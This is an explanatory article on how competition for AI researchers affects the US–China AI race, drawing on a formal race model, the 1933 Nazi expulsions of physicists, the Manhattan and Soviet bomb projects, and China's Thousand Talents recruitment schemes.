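# Competition for AI researchers between democratic and authoritarian states

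## How competition for researchers enters an AI race

In an AI race, several developers each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others because they expect large commercial or military rewards from being ahead. The leading developers are mostly companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. These companies train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. People in the field call any company or institute that trains such models a lab.

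Governments fund, regulate and restrict the labs, and some want programmes of their own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China proposed a programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The proposal was modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The US government's later AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. China, the US's rival in this race, is an authoritarian state, meaning one whose rulers cannot lose power in a free election and answer only weakly to courts and the press. The Chinese government does not own most of the country's leading labs, but it can give them orders that a US administration would struggle to enforce.

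Some participants dislike the word "race". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, objects that the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company instead expects a continuing contest for advantage.

### Why people matter beside chips, data and money

An AI lab needs computing power, data, money and people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that leading AI companies spend far more on computing power than on researchers or data. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs already have world-class talent and are held back by a shortage of advanced chips. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with those labs and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports, but Chinese executives have also complained of the shortage.

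Researchers' small share of a lab's budget is a poor measure of what the lab would lose without them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, 2026) argues that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. Nobody has measured this, but the judgement is hard to dispute, given that each frontier company employs only some thousands of researchers.

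Effective research labour, the number of researchers weighted by how much each contributes, is a better measure for comparing labs than headcount, because a few people can contribute more than a large department. AI systems add to it too, since they now write most of the code at the companies that build them. It is still unsettled how far extra labour can make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found the two to be good substitutes under one set of assumptions and hardly substitutes at all under another.

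Researchers also have tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing and take with them when they move. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, Li Yaqi, who studies US–China AI governance in Singapore, gives the examples of research instincts, management habits, product experience and laboratory culture. Papers, patents and public datasets convey little of this knowledge.

According to *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a small group of talented researchers in universities and government agencies set the pace of computer weather forecasting after the Second World War, and their moves helped decide where the field grew. For example, graduate students of the Japanese meteorologist Shigekata Syono went to the United States, and Carl-Gustaf Rossby went to Sweden. The pool of AI researchers is larger but still small for an industry of this size. About three-quarters of elite AI researchers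 work in the United States or China, according to a count reported in Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

### Four routes from talent to the race

Talent can change who leads a race, and by how much, in four ways.

1. Hiring. A new researcher adds to a lab's effective research labour. If the recruit comes from a rival, the rival loses what the lab gains, so the gap between them moves twice.
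2. Retention. A lab or country keeps the people it has, by making them want to stay or by making it hard to leave.
3. Output per researcher. The same person achieves more with ample compute, good colleagues and a problem worth working on, and less under secrecy rules or fear.
4. Leakage. People who move take know-how with them, and the lab they left loses part of its lead even if it replaces them the next day.

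Measures that prevent research leaks often drive researchers away. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how ideas could leak without anyone changing jobs. A researcher at a US company visits their home country, a US adversary, and officials there demand confidential research ideas before letting them leave. Employing no one open to such pressure would reduce this risk, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and that removing them all at once would drive that talent abroad.

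### The case for freedom, and the cases against it

The argument for a democratic advantage is that the ablest researchers can work almost anywhere, so they can consider more than salary. They prefer places where they can pursue any question, speak freely and leave when they like, and projects whose purpose they trust. They will therefore gather around well-intentioned developers, meaning states or labs that aim at broad benefit and would accept some delay for safety. Those developers gain a lead, and they can use part of it for testing and precautions that a lab in second place would not have time for. This could happen even if most researchers are not idealists. If the pool is small and contributions are very uneven, a few dozen people who turn down higher offers could be enough.

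Each step has defenders. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen, an international relations researcher at Oxford, writes that four English-speaking democracies, including the United States and Australia, owe their scientific standing to the freedom of talented people to arrive, collaborate and leave. The technology writer Azeem Azhar addresses research output in GZERO's *How democracies nurture the growth of artificial intelligence*, arguing that researchers explore less when some questions carry a heavy penalty and nobody knows exactly which ones. On the last step, Anthropic wants democracies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months because it thinks a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. People dispute whether Anthropic, or any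 other lab or state, is well-intentioned.

An authoritarian state also has ways to compete for researchers. It can pay them well. Kelvin Sun, co-founder of a talent-intelligence company, told CNA that top researchers weigh compensation, compute and research freedom, and that cash is what initially attracts them. It can appeal to patriotism, and there is no reason to think that a Chinese engineer who believes in the national project is less sincere than a Californian who believes in a company's mission. It can train so many of its own people that it hardly needs to attract foreigners. It can also forbid researchers to leave, which Yen sees as a basic asymmetry because open societies leave their best people free to go. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* adds that such governments can use state power to drive innovation, and that their surveillance creates a steady demand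 for AI products.

Opponents of AI regulation within the democracies also object that careful developers may repel talent, because researchers and investors will move to whichever jurisdiction regulates least. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects this argument and calls the idea that Chinese AI is a lawless "wild west" largely a myth. If that is right, a researcher who wants to escape rules gains little by moving to China.

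For a well-intentioned developer, the most awkward objection to bidding for researchers is that it may speed up the race. Suppose two labs raise their offers together and draw people out of universities and other industries. The gap between the labs stays the same, but the effective research labour behind frontier AI grows, so powerful systems arrive sooner and everyone has less time to prepare. A democracy's victory would not necessarily be safe either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that AI strong enough to give a state a decisive advantage abroad would also upset the balance of power at home, and that racing reduces the time and transparency that political oversight depends on.

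### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the last step of the argument, how a lead affects safety, as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

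Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *Δ*. If the leader works at safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s − Δ*, and winning that way is worth about *s − Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays only if *s* is greater than *Δ/e*, so the leader can keep its safety at *Δ/e* without provoking a challenge. Halving the enmity raises this safety level as much as doubling the lead does. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40 per cent chance.

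More competitors raise the risk of disaster, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the formula gives an average chance of disaster of two in three for two teams and five in six for five. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. If no team knew any capability, even its own, the average chance for two teams would drop to one in two.

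This only partly supports the argument about talent. A researcher who leaves the second team for the first widens the gap from both ends and makes the race somewhat safer. But the teams in the model all have the same values, and the leader is more careful only because it is ahead. A brilliant recruit who joins a well-intentioned lab in second place narrows the gap and makes the race more dangerous, unless the lab then passes the leader by a clear margin. Researchers who change jobs also tell their new employer what their old one can do, which usually increases the risk in this model. If competition for staff increased enmity between two countries, any given lead would provide less safety.

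The model is deliberately simple, and there is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 volunteers play a race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that players would take more care when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

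In an exploratory analysis done afterwards, the state of play seemed to matter. People chose the unsafe option more often after an opponent had just done so, and more often when behind than when ahead. The effect of position is fragile, because it is statistically significant in the full analysis, which accounts for a player's first move (*p* = 0.048), but not in the one that doesn't (*p* = 0.113). This is mild support for the idea that a comfortable lead makes people more careful, though the evidence comes from a game rather than a lab with investors.

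### Openness as a recruiting tool

Besides money and a cause, labs can offer researchers permission to publish. Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AI researchers prefer employers that let them publish and present at conferences, partly because this builds their reputation with peers and future employers. The motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A lab that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to be open.

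Openness can shrink a leading lab's advantage. If every lab has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, and more labs can come close to the frontier. Bostrom imagines that making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A lab far ahead could do that work and keep its lead, but in a tight race the delay would let a less careful lab overtake it. A lab that publishes to attract researchers therefore gives away part of the advantage it wanted them for. Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods and a lab's goals is plausibly good on balance, so a lab could partly avoid this problem by publishing only those.

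When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work, and openness was part of OpenAI's brand. That openness has largely gone. Chan and colleagues complain that only the companies have much of the data on how far labs have automated their own research. Chinese labs won a following by releasing models that anyone could download, but according to Anthropic, they too now seem to be keeping their best models private.

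### What research freedom consists of

"Free" and "authoritarian" are poor descriptions of the places where researchers work. Alibaba and DeepSeek are private firms, yet the Chinese government has reportedly restricted travel by their staff. A democracy can set up a state-directed programme, in which the government decides the research's goals, staffing or secrecy, whoever owns the lab. The proposed American Manhattan Project for AI would be one. Democratic governments also restrict private labs. Just Security, a US journal of law and national security, pointed out in 2026 that if Washington decides to control access to AI models themselves, access by foreign employees becomes a central problem for the labs. It recommended vetting those employees rather than barring them.

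Dividing research freedom into four parts is more useful, because a country or a lab can grant one and withhold another. The first is the freedom to choose problems, which mainly affects output. Azhar's remark about forbidden questions concerns this freedom, but it may matter little to an engineer whose job is to make training runs cheaper. Commercial labs in both countries also tell their staff what to work on. The freedom to publish helps with hiring and increases leakage, as Bostrom's argument implies.

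Another freedom is to object publicly to an employer or a government. It matters most to the last step of the case for democracies, because a lead doesn't improve safety if the lab uses all of it to go faster, and staff who can protest are among the few people in a position to notice. The remaining freedom is to change employer or country. A state can remove it through exit control, a rule or practice that requires people to get approval to travel abroad. Exit control keeps researchers in the country and limits leakage, but it makes hiring somewhat harder. Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, warns ambitious scientists that going back to China can mean losing the freedom to leave again.

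## Physicists and the atomic bomb in Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union, 1933–1949

In April 1933, about two months after Hitler became chancellor, the German government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. It required the state to retire officials of "non-Aryan" descent, which a later decree defined as having at least one Jewish grandparent, and allowed it to dismiss people whose politics it distrusted. Most German professors were civil servants, and further ordinances covered university staff who were not. Germany led the world in physics at the time. Several of the physicists who lost their posts later worked on the Allied atomic bomb, and Germany never built one. People who believe that tyrannies drive away the talent they need cite this case more than any other.

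### The dismissals

The law at first exempted staff who had been in office since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War or had lost a father or son in it. Many of these people left anyway, and the government ended the exemption in 1935. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) cites an early count of 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15 per cent of the country's 7,266 university researchers. *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45* (Grüttner, 2022) estimates that universities lost around a fifth of their academic staff over the whole purge.

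Estimates of the share of physicists Germany lost under the Nazis run from 15 per cent to at least a quarter. The higher figure covers the whole Nazi period and comes from the publisher Open Road Media's description of Alan Beyerchen's history of German physicists under Hitler. Both figures understate the loss to the field, since the dismissed 15 per cent accounted for 64 per cent of all citations to German physics, according to *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (Physics Today, 2018).

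The magazine also traced where 126 displaced physicists first settled abroad. Thirty went to the United States, 36 to Britain, and nearly half elsewhere, not always to democracies. Turkey, a one-party state at the time, recruited German academics for its universities. The quantum chemist Hans Hellmann fled to the Soviet Union, where the authorities executed him four years later in Stalin's Great Purge.

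The democracies did not compete very hard for these people. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) describes unfriendly American consuls and widespread anti-Semitism in American universities and companies. The chemical firm Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, the "father" of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Many refugees found new jobs through aid committees that fellow academics set up within weeks or months of the law.

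### Refugees and the Allied bomb

Hans Bethe, who lost his post at Tübingen, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, James Franck, Felix Bloch and Victor Weisskopf, all on the 1936 list of displaced scholars that Physics Today used, also worked for the Manhattan Project. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the mathematician John von Neumann helped design the explosive lenses that compressed the plutonium in one type of bomb. The Nuclear Museum's longer list of refugees connected with the project also includes relatives and people who fled other countries, such as Enrico Fermi from Italy. Americans directed the project and made up most of its workforce.

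The refugees made their clearest contribution before the Manhattan Project existed. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both then in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum for the British government (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which will not sustain an explosive chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls concluded that fast neutrons could sustain one in a lump of the rare isotope uranium-235 alone, and that a bomb would need less than about a kilogram of it. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. The physicist Cameron Reed, in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), calls their estimate far too low but their analysis fundamentally sound. The mistake may have helped, since it made a bomb look much cheaper than it was.

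A British committee on atomic energy was about to disband when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls's memorandum arrived, according to Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*. The government reconstituted it as the MAUD committee, but classed both men as enemy aliens and at first told them nothing about the follow-up. The committee's 1941 report built on their work, and *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American programme, treats the report's arrival in Washington as the turning point for a faltering effort. The two men had needed no laboratory and almost no money to change what the British and American governments believed was possible.

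### Measuring what Germany lost and the United States gained

Stories about famous physicists cannot separate the physicists' effect from that of other changes after 1933. German universities also suffered from political interference and then from war, and American science was growing anyway. Waldinger's studies avoid this problem by comparing departments within Germany, which were all under the same regime. Some mathematics departments, such as Göttingen's, lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody. These losses depended on staff members' ancestry and politics, which had no obvious connection with how well a department's students would otherwise have done.

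Waldinger first studied people who received doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors, and used the dismissals to estimate how a fall in quality affected students. A fall of one standard deviation made a student 13 percentage points less likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely ever to become a full professor. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11. Most of the dismissed professors left the country at once, so they could not go on supervising in private.

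In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that losing good colleagues in the same department made the remaining scientists less productive. Departments with dismissals still declined for a long time, because the people they later hired were weaker. If a lab loses its best researchers, those who remain may therefore stay as productive for a while, and the larger damage may come through recruitment and training. But AI researchers work in much bigger teams than mathematicians did in the 1930s, so losing a colleague could hurt them more.

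*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings, using the Nazi dismissals of scientists and the Allied bombing, which hit some science departments and missed others. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) similarly finds that the loss of people explains most of the fall in Ukrainian research after the Russian invasion.

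How much talent matters relative to equipment depends on how easily the equipment can be replaced, so this fourfold difference is not a general rule. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) points out that ordinary laboratory equipment is easy to replace because anyone can buy it. Specialised equipment is harder to replace, and an AI lab without advanced chips is in a worse position than a chemistry department that needs new benches.

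Moser and colleagues studied how émigré scientists affected invention in the country that received them. They chose chemistry because chemists usually patent their inventions, whereas much of the émigré physicists' work was secret. Of 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. The researchers sorted American patents into 166 technical fields in which German or Austrian academic chemists had been active. Émigrés had patented in 60 of these fields, and only other German chemists had patented in the remaining 106. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose 31 per cent more in the émigrés' fields than in the others.

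That comparison would be misleading if the émigrés had moved into fields that were already about to grow quickly, or if American employers had let them into only the less promising ones. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which nobody could have chosen with an American career in mind. The estimated increase rose to 71 per cent, so the émigrés had probably ended up in less promising fields. The estimates shrink most when the analysis allows for each field's earlier growth trend, and their direction is more reliable than their exact size.

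Most of the gain came from American inventors who entered the émigrés' fields, many of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. Inventors already working there did not become more productive. Borjas and Doran, whom Moser and colleagues discuss, found that US mathematicians published less after Soviet colleagues arrived, possibly because the newcomers competed with them for a fixed amount of journal space and other resources. Similarly, if compute is scarce in an AI lab, a brilliant recruit could displace some of the experiments of the people already there.

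### Why Germany did not build a bomb

These studies establish that the dismissals hurt German science and helped American invention. Historians disagree about whether they also kept Hitler from getting the bomb. Gordon Fraser's book *The Quantum Exodus* argues that they did, because Hitler's obsession with the Jews first drove out the necessary talent and then diverted resources that atomic research would have needed (summarised in Chapman, 2013, *Chapman on Fraser, 'The Quantum Exodus'*). The military historian John Keegan, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, was more cautious and called the lost talent one of "a complex of reasons".

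In *Nazis and the Bomb*, Mark Walker, who has spent his career studying the German project, rejects the idea that Germany lacked the scientists. His account is mostly about a decision. The scientists who remained in Germany had identified both routes to a bomb by the end of 1940. The army started a uranium programme in September 1939, and by the end of that year Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist left in the country, had worked out that uranium-235 could serve as an explosive. In 1940 his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, drawing partly on papers from Britain, Denmark, France and the United States, realised that a reactor would produce another explosive, now called plutonium.

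Germany did not need a new weapon while it was winning quickly. The army first asked when it could have an atomic bomb in the winter of 1941–42, when the Soviet Union was counterattacking and the United States had entered the war. The scientists replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would require great resources and a long time. The army kept the work at laboratory scale. Meanwhile, by Walker's account, the regime spent about as much on rockets as the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project.

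The scientists' private conversations fit this account. In 1945 the British interned ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones, where they heard the news of Hiroshima. Walker reports in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that Heisenberg said the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask for 120,000 men. Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because they did not want to succeed, which Erich Bagge, another internee, called absurd. According to *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* in Physics Today, historians generally take the transcripts to confirm that German officials and scientists thought a bomb could not be ready in time for the war.

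Reed's (2025) book review, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists the causes of the German failure as poor coordination, low priority, limited resources, infighting, Allied attacks and the worsening war, and does not mention lost talent among them. But Reed also disputes Walker's claim that by mid-1942 nobody in Britain or America understood bomb physics better than Heisenberg did, and the first document he cites against it is the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. If expulsion hurt the German project, it most likely did so by weakening its grasp of bomb physics. A group that still included Frisch, Peierls and Bethe might have given the army an earlier and more confident answer.

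Even so, it probably would not have been enough. A German army report from early 1942 estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive, which is about right, so the decision did not rest on a bad calculation. Germany would still have had to build huge plants within reach of Allied bombers. The expulsions therefore did much more to speed up the Allied bomb than to prevent a German one.

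Szilard and other refugees knew how good the physicists in Germany were, and in 1939 they persuaded Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Walker finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have spent so much on its own bomb without credible reports of a German project. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams are more careful when they know little about their rivals. The Allied scientists knew little about the German project, but they assumed the worst and hurried.

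By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The American project continued, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave it for reasons of conscience. In June 1945 Franck and several colleagues urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it. They were free to object, at least in private, but the government used the bomb without a demonstration. They had joined the project partly because they feared Hitler, and the government did not need their agreement once the work was nearly done.

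### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, only four years after Hiroshima. Its physicists had very little research freedom. Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, supervised the project, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov led its scientific work. Prisoners built much of Arzamas-16, the closed city where the weapon designers lived. The authorities removed the city from maps, and residents could not leave without permission.

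From around 1930, the Soviet secret police also ran prison laboratories, known as *sharashkas*, where arrested engineers and scientists did technical work in return for better food and a chance of release. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed a wartime bomber in one. For the atomic project, Soviet prisoners worked alongside German specialists at a laboratory at Sungul in the Urals, studying the effects of radiation.

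Stalin's government used rewards as well as fear. In 1946 it raised scientists' pay sharply, and after the test it gave the leading figures cars, country houses and large prizes. Physicists also had some protection from ideology. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* repeats a story that Kurchatov told the authorities to choose between an ideological campaign against "bourgeois" physics and a bomb, and that Stalin chose the bomb. Hitler's government had faced much the same choice in 1933, before anyone knew how much physics would matter in war.

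Soviet forces brought German specialists and uranium back from occupied Germany. Nikolaus Riehl, an industrial chemist, organised the production of pure uranium metal for the first reactors. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who had lost his Berlin professorship under Nazi racial policy, worked on separating isotopes. The Germans helped, especially Riehl, but Soviet scientists led the bomb's design and most of the work.

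The Soviet bomb project's most valuable help came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, worked there with the British team and passed detailed designs to Soviet intelligence. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The democracies had gained from taking in refugees, but Fuchs gave away much of their lead. He acted from conviction, so better pay would not have stopped him.

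### Why it is easier to follow

The Soviet project started with the knowledge that a bomb would work and that a large country could build one within a few years, which the German army had not known in 1942. Stalin could therefore commit enormous resources with little risk of wasting them on something impossible. Soviet managers also used Fuchs's information to rule out dead ends and decide which problems to give to which groups.

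This matters especially when the staff work under threat. On an open problem, most ideas fail, and researchers must be able to admit failure early. People who may go to prison for failing have good reason to avoid risky ideas and hide bad results, and a manager who doesn't know the answer will struggle to catch them. When they follow a known route, the manager can check their results against the original. Kurchatov's designers had an idea for a lighter and more powerful bomb than the American one, but the project's leaders insisted on building a close copy first, and the designers did not test their own design until 1951.

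The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for more than a decade when, in 1934, the Soviet authorities refused to let him return there from a visit home. Keeping him in the country worked rather well, since in Moscow he did the research on liquid helium that later won him a Nobel Prize. But in 1945 he complained to Stalin about Beria's management of the bomb project and argued that Soviet scientists should look for their own, cheaper way to a bomb instead of repeating American work. He left the project and soon lost his institute.

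Soviet scientists could still do original work under coercion. Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues developed a hydrogen bomb largely by themselves in the closed cities, and in 1957 Sergei Korolev, a former inmate of Tupolev's prison laboratory, launched the first satellite. These programmes had priority for people and materials, and their directors could tell whether a rocket flew or a bomb exploded. An unfree state can sometimes lead in a field where its rulers care intensely about a clear goal.

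Soviet computing went less well. By 1951, Sergei Lebedev had one of the first stored-program computers in continental Europe running in Kyiv. At about the same time, the Soviet press began denouncing cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet engineers went on to design some capable machines, but in the late 1960s the government decided, over Lebedev's objections, to base its main line of computers on the American IBM System/360, which dated from 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had launched the next generation.

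Copying computers gave Soviet users access to a large stock of existing software. Lack of freedom was only one cause of the Soviet lag in computing. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable components, Western governments restricted exports, and designers had no competing firms or paying customers to push them to improve. Still, copying was less useful for computers than for the bomb. The first Soviet bomb, though a copy, ended the American monopoly and remained useful for years, whereas a copied computer soon became obsolete, and its engineers had spent their time learning someone else's design.

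### What carries over to AI

The dismissals of 1933 are better evidence about the effects of expelling scientists than about what attracts them. Most of the refugees left because they had lost their jobs and were in danger, whether or not they valued academic freedom. Heisenberg, who could choose, declined offers to stay in the United States when he visited in the summer of 1939, and returned to Germany. The lesson that applies most directly to AI is that a state should not drive out a group of researchers its rivals would gladly employ. Democracies can make this mistake too, as the United States did when it deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen to China in 1955.

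In the 1940s only governments could pay for a bomb, and in wartime they could direct scientists to work on it. Most leading AI researchers now work for private companies and can move to a competitor without leaving the country. A government that wanted to gather them into a national AI project would have to outbid the companies or compel them to cooperate. Rival companies also divide a country's researchers among themselves, so refugees like those who joined the Manhattan Project might today be spread over several labs.

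Technical knowledge also spreads faster in AI than it did in nuclear physics. American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940, and the Soviet Union then needed spies to learn what they had done. AI researchers still publish a great deal, and companies release models that anyone can download and study. A country that is behind can therefore learn much of what it needs legally, and has to recruit people from the leading country mainly for their tacit knowledge.

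Anthropic expects AI to be a contest without a finish line. If so, no single success will settle it the way the 1949 Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly. A lab that catches up with today's best model has to catch up again a few months later, so it is more like the Soviet computer industry than the Soviet bomb laboratory, Arzamas-16. But China's AI industry differs from the Soviet computer industry, because its leading labs are competing companies with millions of users, and their engineers publish original methods that American labs read.

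## China's recruitment programmes and the US China Initiative

Qian Xuesen went to the United States as a student in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the American government accused him of having been a communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, it detained him, then kept him in the Los Angeles area, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in 1955 during negotiations over American prisoners in China, and he then led China's missile programme.

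The US government barred a researcher it distrusted from leaving, then sent him to China, which it had feared he would help. China would probably have built missiles without him, since it also had Soviet help until 1960, but he trained many of the people who later ran its missile programme.

Few later Chinese scientists followed him home. Finn (2007), in *Stay Rates of Foreign Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities, 2005*, used tax records to see which foreign graduates were still working in the United States. Of the Chinese students on temporary visas who received American science and engineering doctorates in 2000, 92 per cent were still there five years later, compared with 42 per cent of South Koreans. The Chinese government decided to pay some of these people to come back.

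### The Thousand Talents Plan

The Communist Party's personnel department started the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008. The plan was aimed at full professors at well-known foreign universities and people of similar standing in companies, usually under 55 and with a doctorate from abroad. Recruits had to work in China for at least six months a year. They received a one-off payment of 1 million yuan, then about $150,000, along with research funding and help with housing and schools. A later option required only two months a year, so a professor could join and keep an American job.

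The youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, made its first awards in 2011. It was open to scientists under 40 with a doctorate and usually three years of research experience abroad. Recipients had to move to China full time, and each received 500,000 yuan for themselves and a start-up grant of 1 to 3 million yuan to build a research group. Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration* lists rival schemes run by Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and says returnees also wanted to be near their families, have higher social standing and take part in national projects.

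Very few non-Chinese people used the youth branch, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. The programme is therefore evidence that an authoritarian state can bring some of its emigrants home, but it provides little evidence on whether such a state can attract foreigners.

Chinese officials stopped publicising the plan in 2018, when American investigators became interested in its members. In 2023 Reuters reported that Qiming, a scheme under the industry ministry, had replaced it. Qiming recruits in sensitive fields such as semiconductors and offers signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan and subsidies for buying a home. It does not publish the names of its recruits, which protects them from foreign investigators and makes the scheme very hard to evaluate.

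### Who accepted, and how they did afterwards

The youth branch is easier to evaluate because the government published names and some people declined their offers. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compares 399 scientists from the first four cohorts with 73 who declined. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarises the main figures in *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

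More than half of the recruits had doctorates from the world's top 100 programmes, and as a group their publication rate put them in the top 15 per cent of active early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames. Those who declined published more, with 2.93 papers a year against the recruits' 2.39, which put them in the top 10 per cent. Of those who declined, 89 per cent already had faculty posts abroad, compared with 14 per cent of the recruits. They also had larger research grants, averaging about $30,000 a year against the recruits' $4,400.

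*China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*, a South China Morning Post article about the study, reports that top researchers also preferred the West because administrators interfere less there. The figures have a simpler explanation than the appeal of freedom to the ablest people. Someone who already runs a laboratory in America gains little from the offer of one in China, whatever they think of the government. Most of those who declined had faculty posts and most of the recruits did not, so comparing the two groups cannot separate this career motive from a preference for freedom.

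Shi and colleagues measured the effect of returning by matching each recruit with a scientist who had a similar education and early record but stayed in academia abroad. After the move, the recruits published 27 per cent more than their matches, and the advantage held for high-impact journals. The gap was widest for last-author papers, where recruits published 2.4 times as many. The last author is usually the head of the laboratory. The figure fell to 1.4 times once the researchers adjusted for funding and team size, which means much of the gain came from those two factors.

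Matching cannot rule out that Chinese universities picked people who were already about to become more productive. Still, these results contain no evidence that moving to an authoritarian state made young scientists less productive. A chemist working in someone else's laboratory in Boston has limited freedom to choose problems, and may gain more with a start-up grant in Shanghai.

### What returnees did for their colleagues

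Research on China suggests that scientists publish more when good colleagues join them, although Waldinger found that German scientists' output did not suffer when they lost such colleagues. *Bootstrapping Science?* (2022) found that members of the youth branch of the Thousand Talents Plan wrote more papers with junior colleagues at their new institutions, and that other scientists in their departments also published more.

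Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou studied returning scientists more broadly in a 2026 working paper, which SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises. They used more than 600,000 papers published from 2003 to 2022 in highly selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, and in general science journals. They counted scientists as returnees if they had Chinese names and their affiliation changed from a foreign institution to one in China. The annual number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees came from the United States.

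Ru and colleagues followed scientists in China before and after their first paper with a returnee. They included only scientists who already had co-authors abroad, to exclude the general benefit of international contacts. The quality of the scientists' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 per cent in the year of the collaboration and about 15 per cent three years later. Returnees may have chosen partners whose work was already improving, which this method would not fully correct for.

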